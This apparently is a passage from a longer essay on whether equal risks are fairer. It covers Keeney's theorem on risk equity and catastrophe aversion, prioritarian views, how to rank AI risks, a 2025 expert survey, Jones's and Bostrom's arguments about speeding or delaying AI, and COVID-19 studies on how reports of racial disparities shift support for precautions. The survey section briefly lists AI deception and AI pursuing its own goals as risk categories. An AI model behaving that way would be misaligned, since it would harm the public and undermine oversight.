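Many people who complain that AI harms mainly the disadvantaged are objecting to unfairness, and a danger to everyone can look fairer by comparison. That assumes an equal risk is better than an unequal one with the same expected number of deaths. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that, under certain conditions, anyone who accepts this assumption must give up the reasonable wish to avoid disasters that kill many people at once.

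### Keeney's theorem with two people

Suppose a danger threatens Ann and Ben and will kill one person on average. The risk could fall on them in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | Ann's risk | Ben's risk | Neither dies | One dies | Both die |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann is certain to die | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A coin toss decides who dies | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
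| Each has a separate 50% risk | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| They live or die together | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Ex ante equity is equality in people's chances of harm before the outcome is known. Every arrangement except Ann's certain death has it. Ex post equity is equality in what actually happens to people, and only the shared fate guarantees it.

Keeney compared arrangements like Ann's certain death and the separate risks. Imagine a planner who judges them only by the number of deaths, and let u(0), u(1) and u(2) be the value the planner gives to none, one and two. Ann's certain death is worth u(1). The separate risks are worth a quarter of u(0), half of u(1) and a quarter of u(2). The planner therefore prefers the separate risks only if

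u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1).

This means that the second death must be less bad than the first. If one death counts as a loss of 10, two must count as less than 20. The planner would then choose a coin toss between no deaths and two deaths over one certain death. Catastrophe aversion is the opposite attitude, a preference for the option less likely to kill many people at once when the expected number of deaths is the same. It requires two deaths to count as more than 20. A planner who looks only at the number of deaths can't hold both attitudes.

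The conflict also arises when nobody is certain to die. If two people face independent risks of death, the chance that both die is one risk multiplied by the other. Risks of 90% and 10% give a 9% chance of two deaths, 70% and 30% give 21%, and two equal risks of 50% give 25%. If one person in a town of 1,000 is certain to die and nobody else is at risk, there is exactly one death. If each resident instead has a separate risk of one in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that at least two people do.

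Researchers have surveyed people about this choice. A follow-up to Keeney's paper, *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), reported that a majority leaned towards avoiding catastrophe rather than equal risk. But Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, cite three later studies in which the public did not favour placing a higher value on lives at risk from large accidents. Several government agencies do give large accidents extra weight. The studies used different questions, so they don't show which attitude is more common, and a majority view wouldn't show which one is right.

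### Linked fates

Keeney's result assumes that one person's death makes another's no more or less likely. That fits heart attacks better than hurricanes, epidemics or software failures. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extended the theorem to risks that are linked. For two people with risks p₁ and p₂, the chance that both die is

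p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their fates. For Ann and Ben with equal risks of 50%, this comes to 25% plus a quarter of ρ. A correlation of −1 is the coin toss, where they never die together. A correlation of 0 gives the separate risks, and a correlation of 1 gives the shared fate, which is the most catastrophic arrangement possible. With each person's own risk held fixed, a stronger link always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic.

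A policy that equalises risks can also change how correlated they are, and the two effects may work against each other. In one of Bernard and colleagues' examples, one person has a 50% risk of death and another has an independent 25% risk, so there is a 12.5% chance that both die. A policy then gives each of them a 37.5% risk. If they now always die together, the chance of two deaths rises to 37.5%. If they never die together, it falls to zero, and the policy has made the risk both more equal and less catastrophic. Bernard and colleagues calculate the critical correlation above which equalising makes the risk more catastrophic. An unchanged correlation is always above it, so Keeney's conflict remains unless the policy lowers the correlation.

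Larger groups are harder to analyse, because knowing how each pair of risks is related is no longer enough to determine the effect of equalising them. In another of their examples, three people face risks that are uncorrelated in every pair. Equalising the risks of two of them removes a 1-in-8 chance that all three die, but raises the chance of exactly two deaths from 5 in 16 to 12 in 16. Someone who most feared losing the whole group would still welcome the change.

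Technology can make risks more equal and more closely linked at the same time. Bernard and colleagues mention a car navigation system that makes up for differences in driving skill but has a bug that could crash every car on the same day. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 careless drivers each have a 3-in-1,000 chance of dying in a year and 500 careful drivers each have a 1-in-1,000 chance, so two deaths are expected. With the new system, everyone's risk is 2 in 1,000, and all of it comes from the bug. Two deaths are still expected, but now because there is a 1-in-500 chance that all 1,000 drivers die. Similarly, if hospitals or banks adopt the same AI model, weaker institutions could catch up with stronger ones, but a single fault could then affect them all.

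Greater equality sometimes has no downside. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, imagine a hurricane that could destroy either of two cities, each with 50 residents. If each city has a 20% chance of destruction, the government can spend its whole emergency budget making one city safe, leaving the other at 20%, or split the budget and bring both down to 10%. Because the hurricane can't hit both cities, there is a 20% chance that 50 people die either way, so splitting the money makes the risk fairer without making it more catastrophic.

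### Whether it is better to die together

Gajdos and colleagues also describe a sinking boat with four passengers and a lifeboat built for two. The skipper, who will go down with the boat, can draw lots for the two seats or let all four passengers board and accept a 50% chance that the lifeboat sinks. Either way, each passenger has a 50% chance of dying. Exactly two passengers die if the skipper draws lots, while either all four or none die if they all board.

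A skipper who wants to avoid the worst disaster will draw lots, but one who thinks it unfair for two people to live while two others drown may load all four. Adler and colleagues report a similar suggestion from the economist Marc Fleurbaey, that it may make more sense to reduce independent risks than a risk that hits everyone equally, because a shared disaster leaves nobody worse off than anyone else.

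Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*, classify the ways of judging such gambles before and after the event. They find that a planner can respect equity at both stages more often when the only outcomes are life and death than when people can also end up better or worse off by degrees. Gajdos and colleagues add a concern for how many others a person dies with. For instance, an army might send soldiers to patrol in a group rather than separately because it believes death is easier to face in company.

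That belief may be true of soldiers who know and trust one another, but it is harder to apply to strangers on different continents, most of whom might not know that the others were dying.

### Two kinds of prioritarian

Prioritarianism is the moral view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. One way to express it is to add up the square roots of everyone's wellbeing. Raising one person's wellbeing from 0 to 25 then adds 5 to the total, while raising another's from 75 to 100 adds about 1.3.

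When outcomes are uncertain, a prioritarian has to decide when to apply the extra weight. An ex ante prioritarian works out each person's expected wellbeing and then takes the square root. An ex post prioritarian takes the square root of each person's wellbeing in every possible outcome and then averages the results. Adler (2025) shows in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* that this choice can reverse the ranking of two policies. The table fills in his example of two women, Lillian and Maya, using square roots and a safe level of 49.

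| | Risky policy, decided by a coin toss | Safe policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lillian's wellbeing | 70 or 30 | 49 |
| Maya's wellbeing | 30 or 70 | 49 |
| Expected wellbeing of each | 50 | 49 |
| Ex ante score | 14.14 | 14.00 |
| Ex post score | 13.84 | 14.00 |

An ex ante prioritarian chooses the risky policy because it gives both women better prospects, but an ex post prioritarian chooses the safe one because the risky one leaves one woman with only 30, however the coin lands.

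Adler thinks the ex post method is clearly better. A planner who picks the risky policy already knows what matters about the outcome, which is that one woman will have 70 and the other 30. Any prioritarian who weights wellbeing in this way considers that worse than 49 each. A fully informed adviser with the same values would therefore recommend the safe policy, and the planner knows this before the toss. Defenders of the ex ante method answer that a planner shouldn't overrule a gamble that improves both women's prospects. Adler replies that the gamble is certain to leave one of them worse off than the safe policy would, and that her loss outweighs the other's gain.

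The ex post method has a drawback, though, when it is used to decide who dies. Suppose surviving is worth 100 to either Ann or Ben and dying is worth 0. Each death then lowers the ex post score by 10, whoever dies and however the victim was chosen. An ex post prioritarian therefore sees no difference between killing Ann for certain and tossing a coin to decide whether Ann or Ben dies, although most people would think the coin toss fairer.

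For each possible outcome, the prioritarian form of Fleurbaey's method finds the level of wellbeing that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it. It then averages these levels across the outcomes.

| Planner's approach | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Counts expected deaths only | All four tie |
| Ex post prioritarian | All four tie |
| Ex ante prioritarian | The three equal risks tie, with Ann's certain death last |
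| Fleurbaey's method | Shared fate, then separate risks, then the coin toss and Ann's certain death tied |
| Catastrophe-averse, counting deaths | The coin toss and Ann's certain death tied, then separate risks, then shared fate |

The last two rankings are exact opposites, although each follows from a concern that many people share. So whether an equal risk of death is fairer depends on whether "fairer" means fair chances or equal outcomes.

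Prioritarianism also favors the poor less in these calculations than its definition suggests. Suppose a rich person's life contains 100 units of wellbeing and a poor person's 49, and that death is worth 0 to both. A planner who simply adds up wellbeing would value saving the rich person about twice as much as saving the poor one. An ex post prioritarian who takes square roots would value saving the rich person at 10 and the poor person at 7, so the rich person would still come first, but by a smaller ratio. The poor person has a stronger claim to help but, on these numbers, less to lose. Adler and colleagues show that an ex ante prioritarian who uses logarithms would value the two rescues equally if both people faced the same risk, and that one who gives still more weight to the worse off would put the poor person first.

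Standard cost-benefit analysis, which measures the value of safety by what people would pay for it, favours the rich more directly because they can pay more. Most governments avoid this by using one average value of safety for everybody. Adler and colleagues note that the IPCC's second assessment report valued lives in poor countries below lives in rich ones, and that this became one of the most debated issues in its economics chapter. An analyst who used such unequal values could find that moving a danger from a rich country to a poor one was an improvement.

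### Extinction is equal without being fair

A 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people has the same expected number of deaths as the certain death of the 80 million poorest. The first is equal both in the risk people face and in what happens to them, while the second is about as unequal as a disaster can be. Anyone who cared only about expected deaths and equality would have to choose the risk of extinction. Most people would probably find that choice appalling, even if they also found the alternative monstrous.

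Extinction is equal because it leaves nobody alive to be better off than the dead. But if equality is good in itself, then making some people worse off without helping anyone must be an improvement in one respect. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this problem the levelling-down objection. A prioritarian doesn't have to accept that conclusion, because prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off and attaches no value to equality itself. If an escaped virus kills a laboratory's cleaner, a prioritarian can deny that the director's death improves anything, since the cleaner gains nothing from it.

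Extinction would not make people's lives equal either. Adler judges policies by their effect on each person's whole life. If everyone died tomorrow, an 80-year-old in Geneva would have lived 75 years longer than a 5-year-old in Chad, who may also have gone hungry. People in poor countries would probably lose more years on average because their populations are younger, even though death rates would be 100% everywhere. Anyone who had waited all their life for conditions to improve would also lose the chance to see them improve.

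People who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone have a strong reason to prevent it, but they can't say that this outcome would be less bad because it would affect everyone equally. Critics who say that unequal harms are unjust can object to those harms without preferring that everyone suffer them.

### Ways out of the conflict

Keeney's theorem applies only to a planner who tries to express every concern through the number of deaths. Keeney and Robert Winkler dropped that restriction in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), whose model evaluates loss of life, ex ante equity and ex post equity separately.

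Suppose a planner is averse to catastrophe and counts one death as a loss of 10 and two deaths as a loss of 22. Suppose also that exposing Ann and Ben to unequal chances adds a loss of 3. The expected loss is then 13 for Ann's certain death, 10 for the coin toss, 10.5 for the separate risks and 11 for the shared fate. The planner prefers every equal risk to Ann's certain death, and among the equal risks prefers the least catastrophic, the coin toss. But if unequal chances add only 0.3, the loss from Ann's certain death falls to 10.3, and the planner prefers it to the separate risks. Fairness and aversion to catastrophe no longer contradict each other, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give fairness, and people will disagree about the number.

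One could also deny that the extinction gamble and the 80 million deaths are equally harmful. Greaves (2014), in *The social disvalue of premature deaths*, points out that the usual ways of valuing a death count only the loss to the person who dies, not the effects on other people. For extinction, those effects include the loss of everyone who would have lived later. If humanity would otherwise have had another 100 billion members, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of a billion future lives in addition to 80 million present ones. Killing 80 million people would also prevent some births, but the survivors could rebuild the population.

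This reason to fear extinction does not imply that an accident is worse just because it is large. On this account, a bus crash that kills 40 people is no worse than 40 crashes that kill one person each. But the argument depends on counting people who will never exist if the disaster happens. Some philosophers hold that failing to bring a person into existence deprives nobody of anything, and anyone who agrees needs a different reason to give extinction extra weight. One possible reason is that the people alive now would lose the future they are working for, including whatever they hoped to leave to their children.

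The conflict between an equal risk and a smaller one also disappears if the total risk can fall. Keeney compared options with the same expected number of deaths, which treats the total risk as fixed. The American limits on fine particles both reduced the total and narrowed the racial gap. Testing an AI system for dangerous behaviour before release could likewise reduce the danger to both rich and poor. The conflict returns when money or time is limited, as it was for the government preparing for the hurricane.

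### Putting other people at risk

So far the danger to Ann and Ben has had no stated cause, but an AI company creates the danger it exposes people to. In *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, another paper from 1980, Keeney observed that projects such as power plants often put a small group at risk while a different group gets the benefit. AI could put everyone at risk while a small group gets most of the benefit. Exposing more people doesn't remove the complaint that some people bear a risk for others' benefit.

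Adler's method judges policies by how well off people end up. Many philosophers think this leaves out the wrong done by the person who imposes the risk. Adler names Frances Kamm, Jeff McMahan and John Oberdiek among those who have written books on saving lives or imposing risk without using his approach. Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk can wrong a person even if no harm results, because it takes away safe options. Someone who sets a trap on a footpath has interfered with everyone who uses the path, including those who happen to step over it.

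If every risk imposed without consent were wrong, though, it would be wrong to drive a car or light a stove, since both put neighbours in some danger. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing a person to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another about equally, and most of them benefit from being allowed to drive.

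Building a system that could kill everyone doesn't easily fit that description, because farmers in poor countries impose no comparable risk on the heads of AI laboratories. The founder and the farmer in the earlier example had the same chance of dying, but only the founder expected to gain overall, so equalizing their risks did not make the arrangement any fairer.

The fact that the founder would die too doesn't give the founder permission to risk everyone else's life. Similarly, a bus driver who overtakes on a blind bend to earn a bonus for arriving early would probably die in the same crash as the passengers. That may show that the driver honestly thought the risk was small, but it doesn't give the driver permission to take it on behalf of everyone on board.

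AI developers have a better defence if the benefits reach the people they endanger. If success were worth three times as much to the farmer, the farmer would also expect to gain overall and might willingly accept the risk. The farmer would then also lose out if the developers refused to build the system. This defence is strong when the risk is small and the benefit is likely, and much weaker when the developers are guessing at both. Expecting someone to benefit is also different from having their consent, which is why a surgeon has to ask a competent patient before an operation that would plainly help them.

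A laboratory can't ask 8 billion people for consent the way a surgeon asks one patient. If each person had a veto, one refusal could block a vaccination programme as easily as a reckless experiment, so any workable form of consent would have to come through institutions that represent the people at risk. Compensation is even harder to arrange. A chemical company can pay the survivors of a leak, but extinction would leave nobody to pay, so people would have to receive anything they are owed for bearing that risk in advance.

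## Which AI risks should come first

Governments and charities can't reduce every danger from AI at once, so they need some way of ranking them. One common rule is to rank risks by expected loss, the chance of a harm multiplied by its size. Prioritarians give a harm more weight when it falls on people who are worse off. Critics who say that talk of extinction delays help for people already suffering usually want to put certain, present harms ahead of uncertain, future ones.

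### The same budget under each rule

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a foundation has $100 million and can pay for only one of three programmes. Safety research would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Correcting automated systems that wrongly deny poor patients medical care would save 1,000 lives. Pandemic preparedness in poor countries would save 800 people from ordinary outbreaks. It would also lower by one in 20,000 the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 60 million people in the poorer half of humanity and 20 million in the richer half.

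| | Safety research | Pandemic preparedness | Correcting automated decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected deaths prevented | 8,000 | 4,800 | 1,000 |
| Of these, in the poorer half | 4,000 | 3,800 | 1,000 |
| Score if deaths in the poorer half count triple | 16,000 | 12,400 | 3,000 |
| Deaths it is certain to prevent | 0 | 800 | 1,000 |

Someone who ranks risks by expected loss would fund safety research first, even though it will almost certainly make no difference, while someone who focuses on harms that are certain would address those first.

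Giving extra weight to the poor has a limited effect on the choice, because the poorer half of humanity would also make up half the deaths from extinction. With triple weight, the foundation would switch from safety research to correcting automated decisions only if the research prevented fewer than 1,500 expected deaths. No weight could justify the switch if the research prevented more than 2,000. The weight matters much more for financial losses, because the same loss hurts a poor household far more than a rich one.

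So the argument is often more about whether to trust the estimate for safety research than about how much the poor matter. If the research lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten million instead of one in a million, it would prevent 800 expected deaths and rank last. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, whereas the foundation can count the patients who got their care back. That is a good reason to prioritise harms that are certain. But a foundation that always did so would never act against extinction, because extinction can't become a present harm while there is still time to prevent it.

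Pandemic preparedness never comes last in this example, whichever of the three rules the foundation uses. Under all three, the size of a danger matters less than how much the money would reduce it, so a huge risk that nobody knows how to lower should get research money at most. A real foundation could also divide its budget, and the first few million dollars in a neglected field probably achieve more than the last few million in a crowded one.

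The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies the expected-loss rule to the whole American economy. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person. How much to spend then depends on whether spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases he tries, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP every year, even if future generations count for nothing. The exceptions are cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

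This is a strong answer to the claim that only people who care about the far future should worry about extinction. But it takes the probability as given, and a similar calculation would justify spending heavily on any danger that somebody thought had a 1% chance of killing everyone.

### What 272 experts ranked highest

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey to compare AI risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what the others wrote, and can revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

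The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI pursuing its own goals, but each rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards.

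A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-wide damage to something like democracy or privacy. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing one if nothing changed. These are the five they rated most severe overall.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
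| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the AI's own aims. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack others. The order within the top five means little, because their average severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

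Five risks stayed above 10% even with safeguards: dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; concentration of power; environmental harm (12%); and inequality and unemployment (11%). People who worry about extinction would see the first two as their concerns, as would critics such as Gebru and Whittaker with the last two. Both groups worry about concentration of power.

These percentages are easy to misread because the threshold for a catastrophe is far lower than Grey and Segerie's, which is a tenth of humanity. Hurricane Harvey killed about 100 people but would have qualified because it caused $125 billion of damage. In forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The top level also has no upper limit, so a risk that might kill two million people and one that might kill everyone could get the same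 score, although the difference matters when ranking risks by expected loss.

The experts may also have been unusually worried, because they specialise in AI risk, many volunteered, and they rated the dangers they work on. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they didn't ask which safeguards would work or how much those would cost. A foundation would therefore need more information to turn the survey's ranking of dangers into a ranking of programmes.

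### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. People who use AI, and members of the public affected by it, scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk. The affected public scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for responsibility but typically 3 or 4 for vulnerability. Governments and regulators also scored high for responsibility. Companies that supply computing power and data were rated the least vulnerable, usually scoring 2.

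Saeri and colleagues compare this with aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients bear the danger while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are supposed to prevent it. In those industries, mandatory standards and the threat of lawsuits push those responsible for safety to be careful. AI has few equivalent pressures so far, and a developer who spends more on safety may fall behind a competitor.

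The study grouped people by their role in relation to AI and divided the economy into 14 industries, but it did not measure vulnerability by income or country. A surgeon in Zurich and a farmer in Chad could therefore both belong to the affected public. The study found a gap between people who create a risk and people who bear it, which is not the same as a gap between rich and poor. The results fit the concentration view, but they would also fit AI endangering every member of the public equally.

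The industry ratings could mislead someone looking for the poorest victims. Experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, and placed agriculture, grouped with mining and manufacturing, among the less vulnerable. Banks rely on AI more than small farms do, but a farmer who loses one harvest may take longer to recover than a bank that loses millions to fraud. The study's definition of vulnerability covered exposure and sensitivity to harm and left out the ability to recover.

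The panel was also poorly placed to judge conditions in poor countries. Of the 211 experts who gave their region, 79% were in North America or Europe, three were in Latin America or the Caribbean, and two were in Africa. A foundation that wanted to prioritize the worse off would have to combine these ratings with separate evidence on who gets hurt.

### Who gains from speed

The discussion so far covers only the dangers of AI. If AI also brings wealth and cures, slowing it down would harm people too, some of whom may be poor or ill.

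In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. Suppose that each year of running an advanced AI makes everyone 10% richer but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of an average American's life at roughly $250,000, which is about 6 times yearly consumption of about $40,000. A 1% chance of death is then an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so running the AI is worthwhile.

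In symbols, it is worth continuing as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, v is the value of a year of life and g is the extra growth. As people get richer, v rises, because another holiday adds less to their lives while death costs them more. With these numbers they should stop when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra income falls. If each doubling of income is worth as much as the last, v rises slowly, and people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra income falls faster, so that there is a limit to how good money can make a life, they might stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should never start.

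Jones calculates the highest yearly risk that people with different incomes should accept for 10% growth. He concludes that poor Americans and people in the poorest countries would be more willing than rich people to take such a risk.

| Yearly consumption | If the value of extra income falls slowly | If it falls faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| $40,000 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $80,000 | 1.5% | 0.8% |

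In the last column, the poorest person would accept about five times as much risk as the richest, assuming everyone's consumption grows by 10%. If the poorest person's consumption grew by only 2%, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 4% to 0.8%, the same as for the richest person with 10% growth.

Medical progress justifies accepting much more risk than money does, because longer lives can make up for a chance of death in a way that more spending can't. Jones also considers a one-time risk of extinction. If the value of extra income falls fast as people get richer, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, but up to 29% if AI also halves the death rate. Without longer lives, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only about 7%.

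### Bostrom on the poor and the ill

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make extinction from AI a serious subject, goes further. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it would then raise life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone at once. If it added only 20 years, the same calculation would justify a risk of up to 33%.

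In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. Waiting lets developers make the system safer, but people go on dying of other causes in the meantime.

Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch of advanced AI than people who are comfortable. They have less to lose and more to gain, and many of them would die before a later launch. Giving extra weight to the worse off therefore makes the best launch date earlier. He argues that this holds for poor countries despite their younger populations, because life expectancy there is so much lower that people still have fewer years left on average.

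He also considers the view that a life is more or less complete at about 70. On that view, the young have the strongest claim because they might not reach 70 if a launch went wrong, so it would be better to wait longer. He rejects it, arguing that old people would have plenty to live for if they were healthy again.

Bostrom's argument is weakest on access. He mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but otherwise sets aside the question of who receives the benefits. Suppose two patients each have ten years to live, and AI medicine would give another 20 years to anyone it reached. A rich patient who is sure to get it should accept up to a 67% risk of death. A poor patient with a one-in-ten chance of getting it should accept at most 17%, and one with no chance should accept none. If the treatment gave 1,400 years, even a one-in-ten chance would justify a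 93% risk. So Bostrom's conclusion holds for people with poor access only if the medical gains are enormous.

Access would probably be slow, as it was for COVID-19 vaccines in low-income countries. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that the early gains from AI will go mainly to owners of capital, highly skilled workers and large technology companies, and will spread more widely as costs fall. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reports that poorer countries have less of the infrastructure needed to benefit from AI.

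Bostrom argues for developing AI quickly because people who are ill can't wait for treatment. They also can't wait for a new treatment to become affordable after its launch, though prices may well fall, as they did for mobile phones. If a treatment takes fifteen years to reach a poor country, a patient there with five years to live will die without it, even if superintelligence arrives tomorrow. Getting existing medicines to that patient would help more than building AI sooner.

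In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects instead that Bostrom ignores future generations, consent and what people actually want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in return for living to 1,000. That is a guess about public opinion, but Bostrom's argument depends on what people in poverty ought to want, and his paper doesn't report asking any of them. Bostrom himself notes that an old person might prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake.

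### Where the two sides can agree, and where they can't

Pandemic preparedness is probably the best investment for people who disagree about which AI risks should come first. Clinics and disease monitoring in poor countries save lives in ordinary outbreaks, and would help detect an engineered virus before it spread to rich countries. Factories that could quickly make enough vaccine for everyone would address both the danger and the inequality in who gets vaccinated first.

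Some safeguards on AI itself also protect both the disadvantaged and everyone else. Saeri and colleagues point out that the same model can help people write malware, spread disinformation and develop weapons. Training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and protecting it from theft can therefore reduce several dangers at once. Making those safeguards work in Zulu or Tigrinya would protect far more people than those who speak these languages. Backup power for hospitals would help in both ordinary blackouts and cyberattacks.

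None of this would stop a superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear, or restore a family's wrongly cancelled benefit. Those problems each need their own money and specialists, and a dollar spent on one can't be spent on the other. Attention may be limited too, though researchers can test whether concern about extinction crowds out concern about present harms.

Safety can also conflict with access. A developer that offers its strongest model only to selected organisations makes misuse harder, but a small hospital or a laboratory in a poor country may have to do without it. Making the model freely available would help them, but it would also help anyone who wanted to design a virus.

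The conflict over delay is the hardest to avoid. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 6.2 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points. If AI would prevent all 62 million deaths, that threshold would rise to almost 0.8 points. Many people who die of disease are old, so counting years of life instead of deaths would strengthen the case for delay. But a badly designed delay might not lower the risk at all, for instance if the work moved to less careful developers.

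If the new treatments reached rich countries first, most of the deaths caused by the delay would occur there. A patient in a poor country who would have died before the treatment arrived even without the delay loses nothing if it comes a year later, but would die in an extinction like everyone else. On those assumptions, people who would get the treatments last have more reason for caution than those who would get them first.

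## How the risk is described and how people respond

Governments are unlikely to spend much on any of these dangers unless voters care about them, and voters may care more or less depending on who they think would be hurt. The first commenter in the forum exchange explained the silence about AI this way. Anyone who warns the public therefore faces a dilemma. Saying that everyone is at risk gives every listener a personal reason to act and might unite people who agree on little else, but it can hide who suffers most. Saying that the poor are at risk is more accurate for many harms, but it may reassure people who feel secure.

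Many people don't notice unequal harm unless somebody points it out, which a slogan about a shared danger would not do. *Who gets sicker and why?*, a study of how parents saw COVID-19, describes three national surveys of Americans in 2020 and 2021. In each survey, more than 75% of people agreed that the old and the chronically ill were more likely to die of the disease. Fewer than 55% agreed that Black people were more likely to die than White people, or that poor people were more likely to die than wealthy people, although American news media had covered the racial gap heavily.

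The other half of the dilemma came up in the Wisconsin Supreme Court in May 2020, during arguments over the state's stay-at-home order. The governor's side pointed to a county where cases had risen by 1,200% in two weeks. The chief justice replied that the outbreak was at a meatpacking plant, not among "regular folks".

### Telling people that COVID-19 was unequal

That exchange opens *Highlighting COVID-19 racial disparities can reduce support for safety precautions* (Skinner-Dorkenoo, Sarmal and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether news of a racial gap makes other people think the same way. In autumn 2020, 1,505 White Americans recruited online each received one of three articles at random. The first described infections in the general population. The second reported that minorities had a disproportionate share of infections and deaths. The third also attributed the gap to long-standing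 inequalities, such as worse access to health care. Participants then rated their fear of the disease, their empathy for those most vulnerable to it, and their support for precautions such as masks and limits on crowds.

| Article | Support for precautions (1 to 5) | Fear (1 to 5) | Empathy (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General population | 4.29 | 2.79 | 5.88 |
| Racial gap | 4.15 | 2.77 | 5.92 |
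| Racial gap and its causes | 4.05 | 2.66 | 5.77 |

The largest drop in support, 0.24 points, is 6% of the scale's length, and people who read the third article still mostly supported the precautions. The researchers had hoped that explaining the causes would soften any backlash, but it didn't. The results for fear and empathy are weaker. The drop in fear was no longer distinguishable from chance once the researchers accounted for political views, and the drop in empathy is small compared with its margin of error.

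Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues suggest that people feel safer when they compare themselves with somebody worse off. The comparison is misleading because learning that another group's risk is higher doesn't lower your own. White people had a lower death rate but still made up most of the Americans who died. The researchers also suggest the third article may have done worst because it made the gap look permanent, and so unlikely to shift towards White people.

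Stephens-Dougan (2022), in *White Americans’ Reactions to Racial Disparities in COVID-19*, found no such effect on White people as a whole. In May 2020, 591 White Americans from a nationally representative panel read about cases and deaths in several states, and half of them also read how many of the dead were Black. Participants had earlier rated how hardworking and intelligent they thought Black and White people were. Those who rated Black people lower than White people on both traits reacted very differently to the extra information from those who rated them lower on neither. The table gives the shares that the study's statistical model estimates.

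| | Without racial figures | With racial figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rated Black people lower on both** | | |
| Wearing a mask is unimportant | 46% | 75% |
| Stay-at-home orders threaten my rights | 27% | 55% |
| **Rated Black people lower on neither** | | |
| Wearing a mask is unimportant | 41% | 37% |
| Stay-at-home orders threaten my rights | 31% | 21% |

A jump from 46% to 75% is very large for a few sentences of text, and it is based on few people. Only 26% of the sample, about 154 people, endorsed either stereotype. Stephens-Dougan later published a correction explaining that the top score meant endorsing both, so the jump applies to an even smaller group. The correction also widened the margins of error, and the tests checked for an effect in only one direction, which makes an effect easier to find. For people who endorsed a single stereotype, the corrected model implies a rise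 from about 44% to 57%.

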